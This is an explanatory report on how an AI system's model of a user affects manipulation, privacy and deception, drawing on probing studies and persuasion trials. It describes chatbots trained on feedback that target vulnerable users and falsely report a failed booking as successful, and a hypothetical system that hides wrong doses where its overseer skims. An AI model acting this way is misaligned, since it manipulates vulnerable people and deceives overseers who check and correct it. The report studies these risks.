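# Which features of an AI system's model of a person matter for manipulation, privacy and deception

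## What it means for an AI system to model one person

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots and AI assistants run on such models. During a conversation, they pick up information about the user, such as a rough age, a job, a mood and sometimes a name. Researchers call this information a user model, whether or not it is correct. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, stress that the object of study is the model's picture of the user, which may differ from the actual user.

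An AI system's model of a user can make the system more helpful, but the same information could also help the system, or the company behind it, manipulate, expose or deceive that user. The extent of this risk depends on the kind of model, and four criteria distinguish the kinds: specificity, causal use, persistence and updating.

### Where a user model can sit

Information about a user can be in four places. The first is the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found traces of a user's age, gender, education and social class in the activations of an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues) later reported the same for several other chatbots.

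The context is the text the model is given, which includes the conversation so far and whatever the surrounding software adds. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, puts a logged-in user's e-mail address in the context. Claude Code also has a memory store, a set of files that accumulate facts about the user across sessions.

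Finally, the weights, the numbers set during training, hold information about people who appear in the training data. When the same researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a famous person's name and profession and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific public achievements for 61 to 71% of the famous people tested. The weights contain little about a private person unless someone trains the model further on that person's messages.

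Information about a person can pass from one of these places to another. Software loads a memory file into the context, and the context shapes the activations, so a trait found in the activations may have come from a line in the file.

### A nurse with a debt and a sister

A hypothetical user, Ruth, asks a chatbot for help with a rota, a household budget and a difficult letter. The system could gather from these conversations that she is a nurse, works nights, owes money and has a sister. All four facts together still fit a great many people, so a system that held nothing else would have only a group profile of Ruth. It could give her sensible advice about sleep and repayments, but it would give the same advice to any other night nurse in debt.

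Ruth's letters also contain facts that distinguish her from other indebted night nurses with sisters. She borrowed the money to pay her sister's rent and told her sister that it came from savings. She agrees to things in the hour after a shift and has usually cancelled them by the afternoon.

### Testing from outside and from inside

A correct answer about a person does not show whether the system used a profile of that person or of people like them. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes an imagined chatbot that imitates the philosopher Derek Parfit and correctly reports that he enjoyed taking photographs. The chatbot might have reached that answer because many people of his background enjoy photography, or because it had a record of his trips to photograph Venice. The answer is the same either way, but something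 about Parfit himself plays a causal role only in the second case.

Further investigation can use behavioural or internal tests. A behavioural test changes a system's input and compares the outputs, and anyone who can use the system can run one. An internal test reads or alters something inside the system, such as its activations or memory files, which requires access that the makers of commercial models seldom give to outsiders. Researchers use two main tools for internal tests.

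A probe is a small classifier that predicts a user's trait from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Chen and colleagues generated thousands of conversations with role-played users whose traits they had chosen, and recorded a list *x* of 5,120 activations for each conversation. They then fitted a list of weights θ so that σ(θ·*x*) gives the probability that the user has the trait. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

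Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, and the model continues from the changed activations. The experimenter finds a direction *v* and adds a multiple of it to the activations *x*, giving *x* + *Nv*. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes how *v* is often calculated, as the average difference between activations from two contrasting sets of texts. If the reply changes when the prompt has not, the altered activations helped produce it.

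A probe can score well on some prompts and still do poorly on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that stated the user's traits outright. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On natural conversations, where they had to recover the model's own guesses about the user, they scored about 0.4. If such a probe were run on Ruth's chats, it could easily miss what the system had inferred from her letters. Probes also detect only traits that somebody thought of in advance. A newer method, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, trains one copy of a model to put activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from those words. The resulting descriptions mention user traits such as gender.

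### Specificity

A user model is specific when it distinguishes the person from others who share her age, job, politics and other group traits. The usual behavioural test is to ask the system the same question twice, once with her history and once with someone else's, and check whether the second answer fits her less well.

The result of a swap depends on whose history replaces the user's own. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from a user's profile. Substituting a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and substituting a similar user's lowered it by 3.6. They also built composite histories from other people's articles, matched to the original on category and text similarity. These lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop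 that was not distinguishable from zero under one of their two error estimates. Most of the loss therefore disappeared once the topics matched. Swapping Ruth's history for a plumber's would prove little, because the test needs a matched control, in her case another night nurse with a debt and a sister. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses matched replacements but warns that they do not identify a causal effect of who the user is.

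Checking how often the system is right about people, without the swap, can mislead. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about social attitudes. For five of the models, the profiles brought the answers closer to those people's real ones. With GPT-5.1, though, 81% of people received answers that were nearer to the centre of their demographic group than their own answers were. When the researchers replaced the model with another real member of the group, the figure was about 50%. The profiles contained only group traits, so the models had nothing individual to work with, but the result does show that a group profile can produce a respectable average score.

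A stricter check compares the system's choices with the person's own. In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), each participant made 30 choices about subtitles, and models that could process images were then given the same choices, with and without a description of that participant. The description barely changed how often the frontier models agreed with the participant, with changes in the agreement rate between −0.001 and +0.002.

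An internal test could train a probe to separate Ruth's conversations from those of matched nurses, then try it on conversations not used in training. The probe could succeed just by recognizing her spelling. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Written user profiles formed neat clusters in a model's activations, and editing a profile moved its position smoothly, but the clusters followed the wording of the profiles. A probe for the genre that users had actually reviewed most was right 45% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the most common genre.

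### Causal use

A user model has causal use when changing it, with all else fixed, changes what the system says or does. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) point out in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* that a probe can decode a trait from the activations even when the trait has no influence on the answer, so a probe cannot establish causal use.

Their own behavioural test used 50 sets of matched conversations. Within each set the topics stayed the same, but some versions included hints about the user's race, gender or age where a neutral version had filler. Every version ended with the same request for five films. A similar test for Ruth would use two copies of a chat, identical except for a sentence about the debt in the second, and end both by asking where to spend a week off. If the system suggests cheaper hotels in the second copy, the sentence made the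 difference. The system may still not have concluded anything about Ruth, since the word "debt" could lead to cheaper suggestions by association alone.

The internal test changes the representation itself. Yan and colleagues found the direction in the activations that separated hinted from neutral conversations, removed it while the model was writing, and checked whether the recommendations moved back towards the neutral ones. One could likewise remove the direction for "in debt", or steer the model towards "comfortably off", without changing Ruth's words.

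Steering can also produce false positives, because any large enough change to a model's activations can disturb its answers. When Holmov and colleagues added a random direction to Qwen3-8B's activations, 27% of its answers about the user flipped. A real effect has to be larger than the effect of a random direction. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that steering also works unevenly across prompts and can overshoot. Even a clean result is not evidence that the representation is specific to one person, because the model would suggest cheaper hotels to any nurse who mentioned a debt.

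### Persistence

Persistence means that the system keeps information and attaches it to the same person across turns, sessions or tasks. To test this from outside the system, a tester can have Ruth mention her debt on Monday, then open a new conversation on Thursday and ask whether she can afford a course, without mentioning the debt again. Someone else should ask the same question from another account, to check that the system links the debt only to Ruth. If Thursday's answer to Ruth allows for the debt, the system probably kept the information, but it could also have inferred the debt afresh from Thursday's message. That message should therefore contain no hints about the debt.

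An auditor can also check internally by opening the memory store or, within one long conversation, by running a probe many turns after she mentioned the debt. Finding the record does not show that the system reads it. In the experiments on Claude Code, the memory index listed a separate file on the user's identity. Claude never opened that file, but the index line gave it the user's name and employer, so an auditor who only counted files would have misjudged which one mattered.

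### Updating

Updating means revising the user model when new evidence about the person arrives. If Ruth clears the debt and moves to day shifts, the behavioural test is to tell the system, change the subject, and later ask for help with next month's budget. The test is harder when the evidence is indirect, such as a question about what to do with the money that used to go on repayments.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed probe readings of the system's internal state beside the chat. Every trait started at "unknown", and the readings changed as the conversation went on. A changing reading is limited evidence that the system has updated its whole model of the person, because the system may be following the latest message while an old record remains unchanged in the memory store and could affect a later conversation.

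Where the user model is stored also affects how it can be updated. Annoni and colleagues observe that people change while a language model stays the same after training ends. Weights that recorded Ruth as a night nurse would keep doing so until somebody retrained them, and until then any correction would have to come through the context or the memory store.

### Three harms

Manipulation influences a person by exploiting a weakness or hiding its purpose, whereas persuasion by good reasons gives her facts and arguments that she can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes the two by whether the influence respects or bypasses the person's capacity to reason. It counts the attempt itself as a harm of process, and a damaging change in belief or behaviour as a separate harm of outcome.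 A chatbot that shows Ruth the interest rates on two loans is persuading her. If it makes the offer just after a night shift, because that is when she says yes, and adds a remark about letting her sister down, it is manipulating her. This manipulation is targeted because it draws on information about her.

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises the exploitation of vulnerabilities and treats covertness as common. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) reports that many researchers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. Ruth might recognise that the remark about her sister was meant to manipulate her and still give in, so the definition used here covers influence that either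 exploits a weakness or hides its purpose.

A person loses privacy when a system, or whoever operates it, obtains or reveals something about her that she did not choose to disclose in that setting. One way this happens is attribute inference, or working out an undisclosed trait from what she wrote. For example, Ruth never states her income, but her budget questions imply it. The other is re-identification, or linking an anonymous record to a name, as when somebody connects an unsigned forum post about a secret loan to the Ruth who wrote the letters. She can lose privacy even if the system never acts on what it has learned.

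Deception is causing a false belief in someone because the belief serves the system's goal. We can use this definition without settling whether software has intentions. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2023) requires only that the system systematically cause false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. An error can also cause a false belief, but not because the belief serves a goal. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) treats an invented reference as a mistake when the model invents it because it has no access to the real one, and as deception when the invention works as a strategy to shape what the reader believes.

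Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. This report covers it separately because its target is an overseer, someone who checks, rates or can correct the system. Suppose Ruth's hospital asks her to approve an AI system's summaries of patient records, and some of the summaries contain wrong doses. The system is unreliable if the errors occur at random, but it is deceiving Ruth in particular if it gains from her approval and the errors appear on the last page, on the mornings when she tends to skim.

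The starting hypothesis is that targeted manipulation requires the system's model of a person to affect its behavior (causal use), loss of privacy requires the model to contain details particular to that person (specificity), and deception of a particular overseer requires the model to last over time (persistence) and change with new information (updating). The rest of the report tests this hypothesis.

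## The argument for what each risk requires

The hypothesis makes three claims, each that a particular harm cannot occur unless the system's model of the person has a certain feature. One clear case of the harm without the feature refutes the claim. A feature that turns out not to be necessary is still aggravating if it makes the harm more likely or worse, and is irrelevant if the harm is much the same without it.

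### Manipulation

The best argument for requiring causal use starts from the definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined it in 1978 as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of theirs. To play on a weakness, a manipulator has to suppose that the target has it and act on that supposition. If a chatbot had a record that Ruth agrees to things after a night shift, but would have sent her the same offer at the same hour without it, the chatbot did not use the record to manipulate her.

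However, the supposition can be about people in general. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, and a chatbot could always use the first wording without knowing anything about the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as manipulation, but nagging is a clearer case. A teenager who nags for a new phone has to be persistent, in the everyday sense, but doesn't need a theory of the parent.

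*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes biases that affect most people from the fears and circumstances of one person. It also discusses "dark patterns", website designs that work against the user, such as a free trial that becomes an automatically renewing subscription. The designer may have had a weakness in mind, but the running system does not have to represent a user such as Ruth. Manipulation as such therefore does not require causal use of a model of the person.

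Causal use is necessary for targeted manipulation, almost by definition. If swapping Ruth's information for someone else's changes neither the message nor its timing nor who receives it, nobody has targeted her. But the information may be used outside the system that writes the message. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* recounts that John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign distributed two million copies of a pamphlet on his support for civil rights to African American churches. The campaign targeted readers by choosing where to send the pamphlet. A lender could likewise give a chatbot a list of indebted nurses and one fixed script. Testing the chatbot alone would show no causal use, so the test has to cover whatever picks the recipients.

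How much a sender gains by targeting is a separate matter, and it has a simple formula. Let *u*(*m*, *T*) be the number of points by which message *m* moves a listener of type *T* towards what the sender wants. A sender who knows each listener's type can choose the best message for each. A sender who does not know has to choose the one message with the best average. The gain from personalisation is the difference:

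G = E[max over *m* of *u*(*m*, *T*)] − max over *m* of E[*u*(*m*, *T*)]

Here E is the average over all listeners. In an example with two equally common types of listener, message A moves the first type 12 points and the second 6, while message B moves the first type 6 points and the second 12. Sending either message to everyone moves listeners 9 points on average. Sending each type the message that moves it more raises the average to 12, so tailoring gains 3 points.

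Now suppose that A moves the first type 12 points and the second 8, while B moves them 6 and 5. The types still differ in how easily they are swayed, but A is best for both, so a sender who knew everyone's type would still send A to everyone. Knowing the types gains the sender nothing here, because tailoring helps only when the best message differs between listeners.

Medical statisticians draw the same distinction. *Quint*, an article on software for finding groups of patients who respond differently, calls it a qualitative interaction when treatment A works better for some groups and B for others. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* suggests that effects in opposite directions may be uncommon in medicine. This is only an analogy, but if persuasion is similar, one good message will often do about as well as many tailored ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using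 AI* found no evidence that customised messages beat a single generic one.

The formula also assumes that the sender knows the listener's type for certain. If the sender in the first example guesses the type correctly with probability *q*, the tailored message moves people 12*q* + 6(1 − *q*) points on average, which is 6*q* − 3 points more than the 9-point alternative. This gain is 1.5 points if three in four guesses are right, and zero if the sender guesses by coin flip.

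None of this requires specificity, though specificity can aggravate the risk. The sender in the example needs only a group profile: which half of the population a listener belongs to. MIT News reports a study of political advertising in which targeting on one attribute was as effective as targeting on several. More detail helps the sender only if people within a group differ in which message works best on them. "Tired shift worker in debt" is enough to time a loan offer to Ruth, but the remark about letting her sister down depends on information from her letters.

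A small average gain can hide a serious harm. Suppose one listener in ten is exploitable. A dishonest message earns the sender 10 points with that person and loses 10 with each of the other nine, who see through it, while an honest message earns nothing with anyone. Sent to everyone, the dishonest message averages −8, so a sender who can't tell which listeners are exploitable stays honest. A sender who can tell uses it only on the exploitable listeners, for an average gain of one point, all of it from the people least able to resist. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots that singled out vulnerable users even when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable.

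Persistence and updating also make manipulation worse but aren't required for it. A system can spot a weakness and exploit it within one reply. Storing a record of Ruth's debt gives it more chances to do so, and updating that record stops it from using a weakness she no longer has. Change over many sessions is poor evidence that memory caused it. In a five-day Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (2026), several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

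### Privacy

The case for specificity is that information that fits a million people does not seem to expose any one of them. In a primer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, uses bits to measure the information needed to single someone out. A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of people carries −log₂ *p* bits, so each bit halves the number of people who fit. Singling out one of the world's roughly 8 billion people takes about 33 bits, because log₂ of 8 billion is 32.9.

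Ruth's four group traits fall well short of that. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that one person in 250 is a nurse, a quarter of nurses work nights, a quarter of those owe money, and half of those have a sister. One person in 8,000 then has all four traits, which gives 13 bits and leaves a million candidates. Her birthday, without the year, adds 8.5 bits and leaves about 2,700. If she lives in a town of 80,000 people, the town adds another 16.6 bits. The total is then 38 bits, and the expected number of other people who fit is about 0.03.

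The bits add up in this way only if the facts are independent, or if each fraction is taken among the people who fit the earlier facts. A star sign carries 3.58 bits on its own, but it adds nothing once the birthday is known. If only the month is known to be December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* assumes independence when it adds 13.8 bits for a US postal code, 1 for sex and 14.9 for date of birth. The sum, 29.7 bits, is in theory more than enough to single out one person in a population between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹.

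Even then the result is a probability. Hayes (2014), in *Uniquely Me!*, reports the objection that nobody can prove a combination of traits unique without a perfect register of the whole population. But long records usually contain far more than 33 bits. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* lists successful attacks on browsing histories, credit card data and writing style, and concludes that data with very many attributes is inherently vulnerable.

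A smaller pool of candidates also reduces the information needed to identify a person. Someone who already knows that an unsigned post came from one of 2,000 hospital employees needs only 11 bits to identify the author, although "nurse" also reveals less inside a hospital. On a ward with one indebted night nurse, Ruth's group traits would be enough to identify her. Re-identification requires specificity, but a system can get that specificity by combining ordinary traits.

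Other losses of privacy do not depend on identifying anyone. Suppose Ruth leaves a chatbot open on a laptop and her sister sees its advice on paying off a loan. The sister already knows whose chat it is, so the system does not need to identify Ruth. It reveals one trait, having a loan to pay off, which Ruth shares with millions of people but was hiding. A defender of the hypothesis might answer that the trait and the laptop together form a record specific to Ruth. But then every service with a login would pass the test, and specificity would no longer distinguish a model of Ruth from a profile of people like her.

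A wrong inference can also do damage. The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* describes a test in which GPT-3.5-turbo guessed traits of dating-site users from essays they had written. It was right about gender 86% of the time but about sexuality only 67% of the time, while a baseline that used only each group's share of the population was right about sexuality 93% of the time. Someone wrongly labelled gay by such a system could lose a job over it, and the label would be just as harmful even though it fits many other people.

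It is debatable whether a mistake of this kind is a loss of privacy or some other wrong, because the system has not learned anything true. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) defines privacy loss as reduced control over personal information that someone collects, infers, keeps or reuses beyond what the user understands or authorises. A wrong guess fits that definition fairly well.

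It is harder to say what is wrong with an inference that nobody ever discloses or uses. One answer is that the inference is already a harm. *Language Models Model Us* points out that users might prefer a model not to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs, whatever happens next. An inference also creates a risk for as long as it exists, because someone could later disclose or use it. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used such detection to target advertisements, but Susser and colleagues note that it did not deny that it could.

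The opposite answer is that a guess harms nobody if it changes nothing. Predicting text well involves guessing about its author, so the first answer would imply that almost every conversation with a language model violates someone's privacy. Li and colleagues lean towards the second answer. They write that disclosure alone does not establish privacy loss, and that the concern is use which the person neither expects nor controls. But their definition also includes unauthorised inference and retention, so they do not settle the question.

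Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether the guess is stored. A guess held only in a model's activations, which disappears with the chat, resembles a stranger's silent guess on a train. If the same guess is saved in a memory file, an employee, a thief or a court could read it later. The definition used here supports the first answer because it counts obtaining undisclosed information as a loss, but storing the information makes that loss much worse.

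Causal use is not necessary on either answer, because somebody can steal Ruth's file from a system that never consulted it. Causal use can worsen the harm, though, because replies that depend on a hidden trait can reveal it. Updating matters less, because Ruth's birthday will identify her as well next year as it does now, and a debt she has paid off may still embarrass her. If the original inference was wrong, updating it may even protect her.

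### Deception of an overseer

*Language Models Model Us* also argues for the third claim. It compares a deceptive AI system to a con artist running a long con, a fraud that depends on keeping the victim's trust for weeks or months. A single claim that the victim finds unbelievable can end that trust for good. The victim's existing beliefs, including those created by earlier lies, determine which new claims they will find believable. So a con artist who tells many interconnected lies needs a strong model of the victim.

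Sustained deception also requires persistence and updating. Suppose the system whose summaries Ruth approves includes a wrong dose in one of them, and on Monday it tells her the cause was a typing error in the ward's records. On Thursday a pharmacist tells her the records were correct. If the system repeats Monday's explanation on Friday, she will probably stop trusting it. To keep deceiving her, it needs a record of what it told her, and it needs to detect that her beliefs have changed.

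This is an argument, not a finding. The experiment in the post measured guesses about demographic traits, and the post acknowledges that sophisticated deception would require knowing much more, such as the listener's beliefs and credulity. It suggests measuring how well a model understands a user by how well it predicts the user's words, using roughly the average of −log *p* over recent text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each word. A low score would mean good prediction, but it would not show that the model had tracked any particular false belief.

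A chatbot can tell a single lie without knowing who the user is, remembering them or following their beliefs. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give worse ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and after training it claimed that the booking had succeeded. This lie works on anybody who cannot see the tool's output.

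A system can also sustain a lie without a model of the listener. If Ruth had no way to check the doses, the system could tell every reviewer the same false story for a year. To stay consistent, it would need a record of what it had said, but not of what she believed. The long-con argument applies when an overseer can learn things from other sources and the system has to adapt.

Even then, the language model itself may keep nothing between sessions. It could continue Monday's lie on Friday by rereading a saved log of the system's dealings with Ruth. The whole system then has persistence, though the network alone does not. This matters to an overseer because she can read or delete a file far more easily than she can find a belief about herself in billions of weights. Ruth might also supply the record herself by quoting Monday's explanation in Friday's question.

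The hypothesis seems wrong to leave causal use out of the third claim. A system could keep a perfect, up-to-date record of Ruth's beliefs and still not be deceiving her in particular, if its reports would have been the same without that record. Deceiving one overseer over a long period also seems to require specificity. A profile that fits another night nurse with a debt and a sister as well as it fits Ruth would leave out the story Ruth heard on Monday and her conversation with the pharmacist, so the system could not use it to work out which lie Ruth would still believe.

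Hiding the overseer's identity should therefore help. A model that knows nothing about its rater can exploit only weaknesses that all raters share. In the formula, it has to choose one message for everybody, so it loses the gain from personalisation. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish limits that affect all users equally, such as not seeing everything the system does, from vulnerabilities that only some users have.

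Anonymity does not remove the limits that all raters share, so the booking lie would work just as well on an anonymous rater. A model with no information about its raters can also exploit a weakness that only a minority have, if the attempt loses little with the rest. In the earlier example, an uninformed sender stayed honest because nine listeners in ten punished the dishonest message. If those nine had ignored it instead, the message would have gained a point on average, and an uninformed sender would have sent it to everyone.

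Anonymity may also be hard to maintain. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down reveals at most one bit, but written comments reveal much more. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that models can name some authors from their writing, most often authors already familiar to them. An obscure rater like Ruth is therefore less likely to be named, but a system that cannot name her could still infer her group traits.

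### Predictions to be tested

The entries below are predictions from these arguments, not findings. An experiment would refute a "necessary" entry if it removed the criterion and the harm still occurred. It would count against an "aggravating" entry if adding the criterion made the harm neither more likely nor worse. Persistence here includes storage in a file that the system rereads.

| Harm | Specificity | Causal use | Persistence | Updating |
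|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation with one message for everyone | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Targeted manipulation | Aggravating; a group profile may suffice | Necessary | Aggravating | Aggravating |
| Inferring or exposing a sensitive trait | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating | Irrelevant, or protective if it corrects an error |
| Re-identification | Necessary | Irrelevant | Aggravating, because details accumulate | Irrelevant |
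| A single lie that would work on any overseer | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| A single lie fitted to one overseer | Aggravating; a group profile may suffice | Necessary | Aggravating | Aggravating |
| A long deception of one overseer who can learn the truth elsewhere | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary, unless she supplies the record herself | Necessary |

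## Manipulation: trials with people and simulated training

If a chatbot can use information about people to manipulate them, giving it more information should make it more effective. Researchers have tested a version of this idea in randomised trials. Participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a chatbot, and the same chatbot is given information about some participants but not others. If opinions move further in the group it has information about, the information caused the difference.

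Most of these trials measure persuasion, not manipulation. The chatbots argue about politics, and nobody tells them to exploit a person's weaknesses. The results are still relevant because they show how much a system gains from causal use, the only criterion that targeted manipulation seems to require.

### The largest trial

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. When the model had no personal information about them, participants moved 8.5 points further toward the position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

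The researchers gave the model personal information in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating and their own short explanation of it to the prompt.

The next method was fine-tuning, or further training, on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. About half of these conversations came with the rating, the explanation and nine more facts about the person: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how important the issue was to them.

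The last method used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model chose which one to send. In a random half of the conversations, the reward model also received the participant's rating, explanation and nine facts.

In results pooled across methods, personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which made an 8.5-point effect about 5% larger. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible.

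In the supplement to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, estimates of the gain from personal information range from −0.20 to 0.94 points. The highest estimate was for fine-tuning combined with the reward model. Its interval reached 1.81, so the gain in that case could exceed one point.

The 0.43 points measure the effect of giving the model information about participants in advance, not the effect of having a user model at all. Even without that information, a model could learn about participants from what they typed. Someone who opposes a policy will probably reveal that, and some of their reasons, in the first message or two, which is most of what the prompt method supplied.

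A fixed message cannot adapt to its reader, so it provides a rough baseline for conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points more. Part of that difference may come from responding to the individual, but the conversations also contained more arguments, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

Comparing the prompts suggests that the amount of argument mattered more. Two of the eight strategies relied on the participant's own outlook. Deep canvassing, which draws out the person's views before arguing, did 1.53 points worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which connects the position to the person's core values, did 0.78 points worse. Both also produced fewer checkable claims, and across prompts each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

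When instructed to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more claims, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. A system could therefore mislead many people without a model of any of them. This supports the prediction that manipulation with one message for everyone requires none of the four criteria, although an inaccurate claim in an argument is not always manipulation.

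### What the 81.2% figure compares

People often cite a smaller trial as evidence that personalisation is powerful. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had Americans debate a live opponent online, either another person or GPT-4. They randomly assigned each participant a topic, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and a side to defend. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

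This working paper had 820 participants. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their personal information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated another human, with a wide interval of 26.3% to 161.4%. In the journal version, which had 900 participants, the increase was 81.2%.

That percentage compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human opponent without it, so it reflects both replacing the human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the information. GPT-4 without the information had 21.3% higher odds than a human, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 1.5, so the information itself raised GPT-4's odds by roughly half. That is still a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because each of these conditions had 150 debates.

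Later papers report the comparison imprecisely. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives the right baseline but credits the whole 81.2% increase in odds to personalisation. It also lists a 64.4% success rate for GPT-4 as a separate result. The two numbers appear to be the same finding, because raising even odds by 81.2% gives odds of 1.812 to 1, and 1.812/2.812 is 64.4%. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) rounds the 64.4% to two-thirds of trials and presents it as a sign of how potent personalisation is.

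*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) instead understates the effect of personalisation, describing it as ineffective in the study with 77,000 participants. The interval in that study excluded zero, so the effect is better described as small.

The two trials may conflict less than they appear to. Participants in the debates defended a randomly assigned side, and people might give up an assigned position more readily than one they hold. The debate result is also uncertain enough that the true effect could be much smaller. The larger trial is much better evidence about the average effect of personal information on political opinions.

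Human debaters who received the same personal information did not become detectably more persuasive (p = 0.38). This matters for the causal-use criterion because a debater can have a profile of someone without being able to use it.

### Personality, money and bodily signals

There is less evidence on personalisation than the number of persuasion papers suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study in its structured review that explicitly implemented personalisation, so the overall average from such a review does not show how much personalisation adds.

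Individual experiments have produced different results, partly because they used different information about people. Salvi and colleagues review three of them. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found that its targeted messages had no significant advantage over untargeted ones. Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements for different personality traits, and the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive.

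*Personalized to Persuade* raises the possibility that knowing someone's personality traits and moral values would help persuaders more than knowing their age and party. If so, persuaders would gain more from causal use than the largest trial suggests. They still would not need specificity, because a profile of an anxious, conscientious person fits millions of people.

Some apparent successes of personalisation disappear with a proper control. *Personalized to Persuade* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy when the data were analysed after the fact. The researchers then ran another experiment that included a group without personalised answers, and the paper counts the result among those where personalisation did not work. Personalisation may have looked effective in the earlier analysis because it is easier for chatbots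 to personalise when a participant is already talkative and receptive.

Studies involving money mostly compare AI with people. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed humans in donation appeals across levels of personalisation. As with the 81.2% figure, a lead over human writers does not show how much the personal information contributed.

The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade people without knowing more about the person being persuaded comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems prompted to supply information moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and chosen which ones to argue. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying its replies, the AI still led by 4.1 points.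 In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6 points. The restricted AI exchanged about as many turns with participants as the unrestricted one (6.4 and 6.5), so it had a similar number of chances to learn about them. Any information it had about them was not enough to beat the debaters without the advantage of writing more.

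Bodily signals could provide more information about a person than a questionnaire. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies persuasion by a chatbot that adapts to a user's physiological state without telling the user. These signals are specific to one person at one moment, so a chatbot that relied on them would have to keep updating. Ruth will probably still be in debt next week, but a reading of how tense she is may be out of date in minutes.

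*Sensed but Not Told* separately measures how persuasive people find the chatbot and how much their attitudes change. This is sensible because, in earlier charity experiments the paper reviews, changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. Asking Ruth whether a chatbot had influenced her would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it had.

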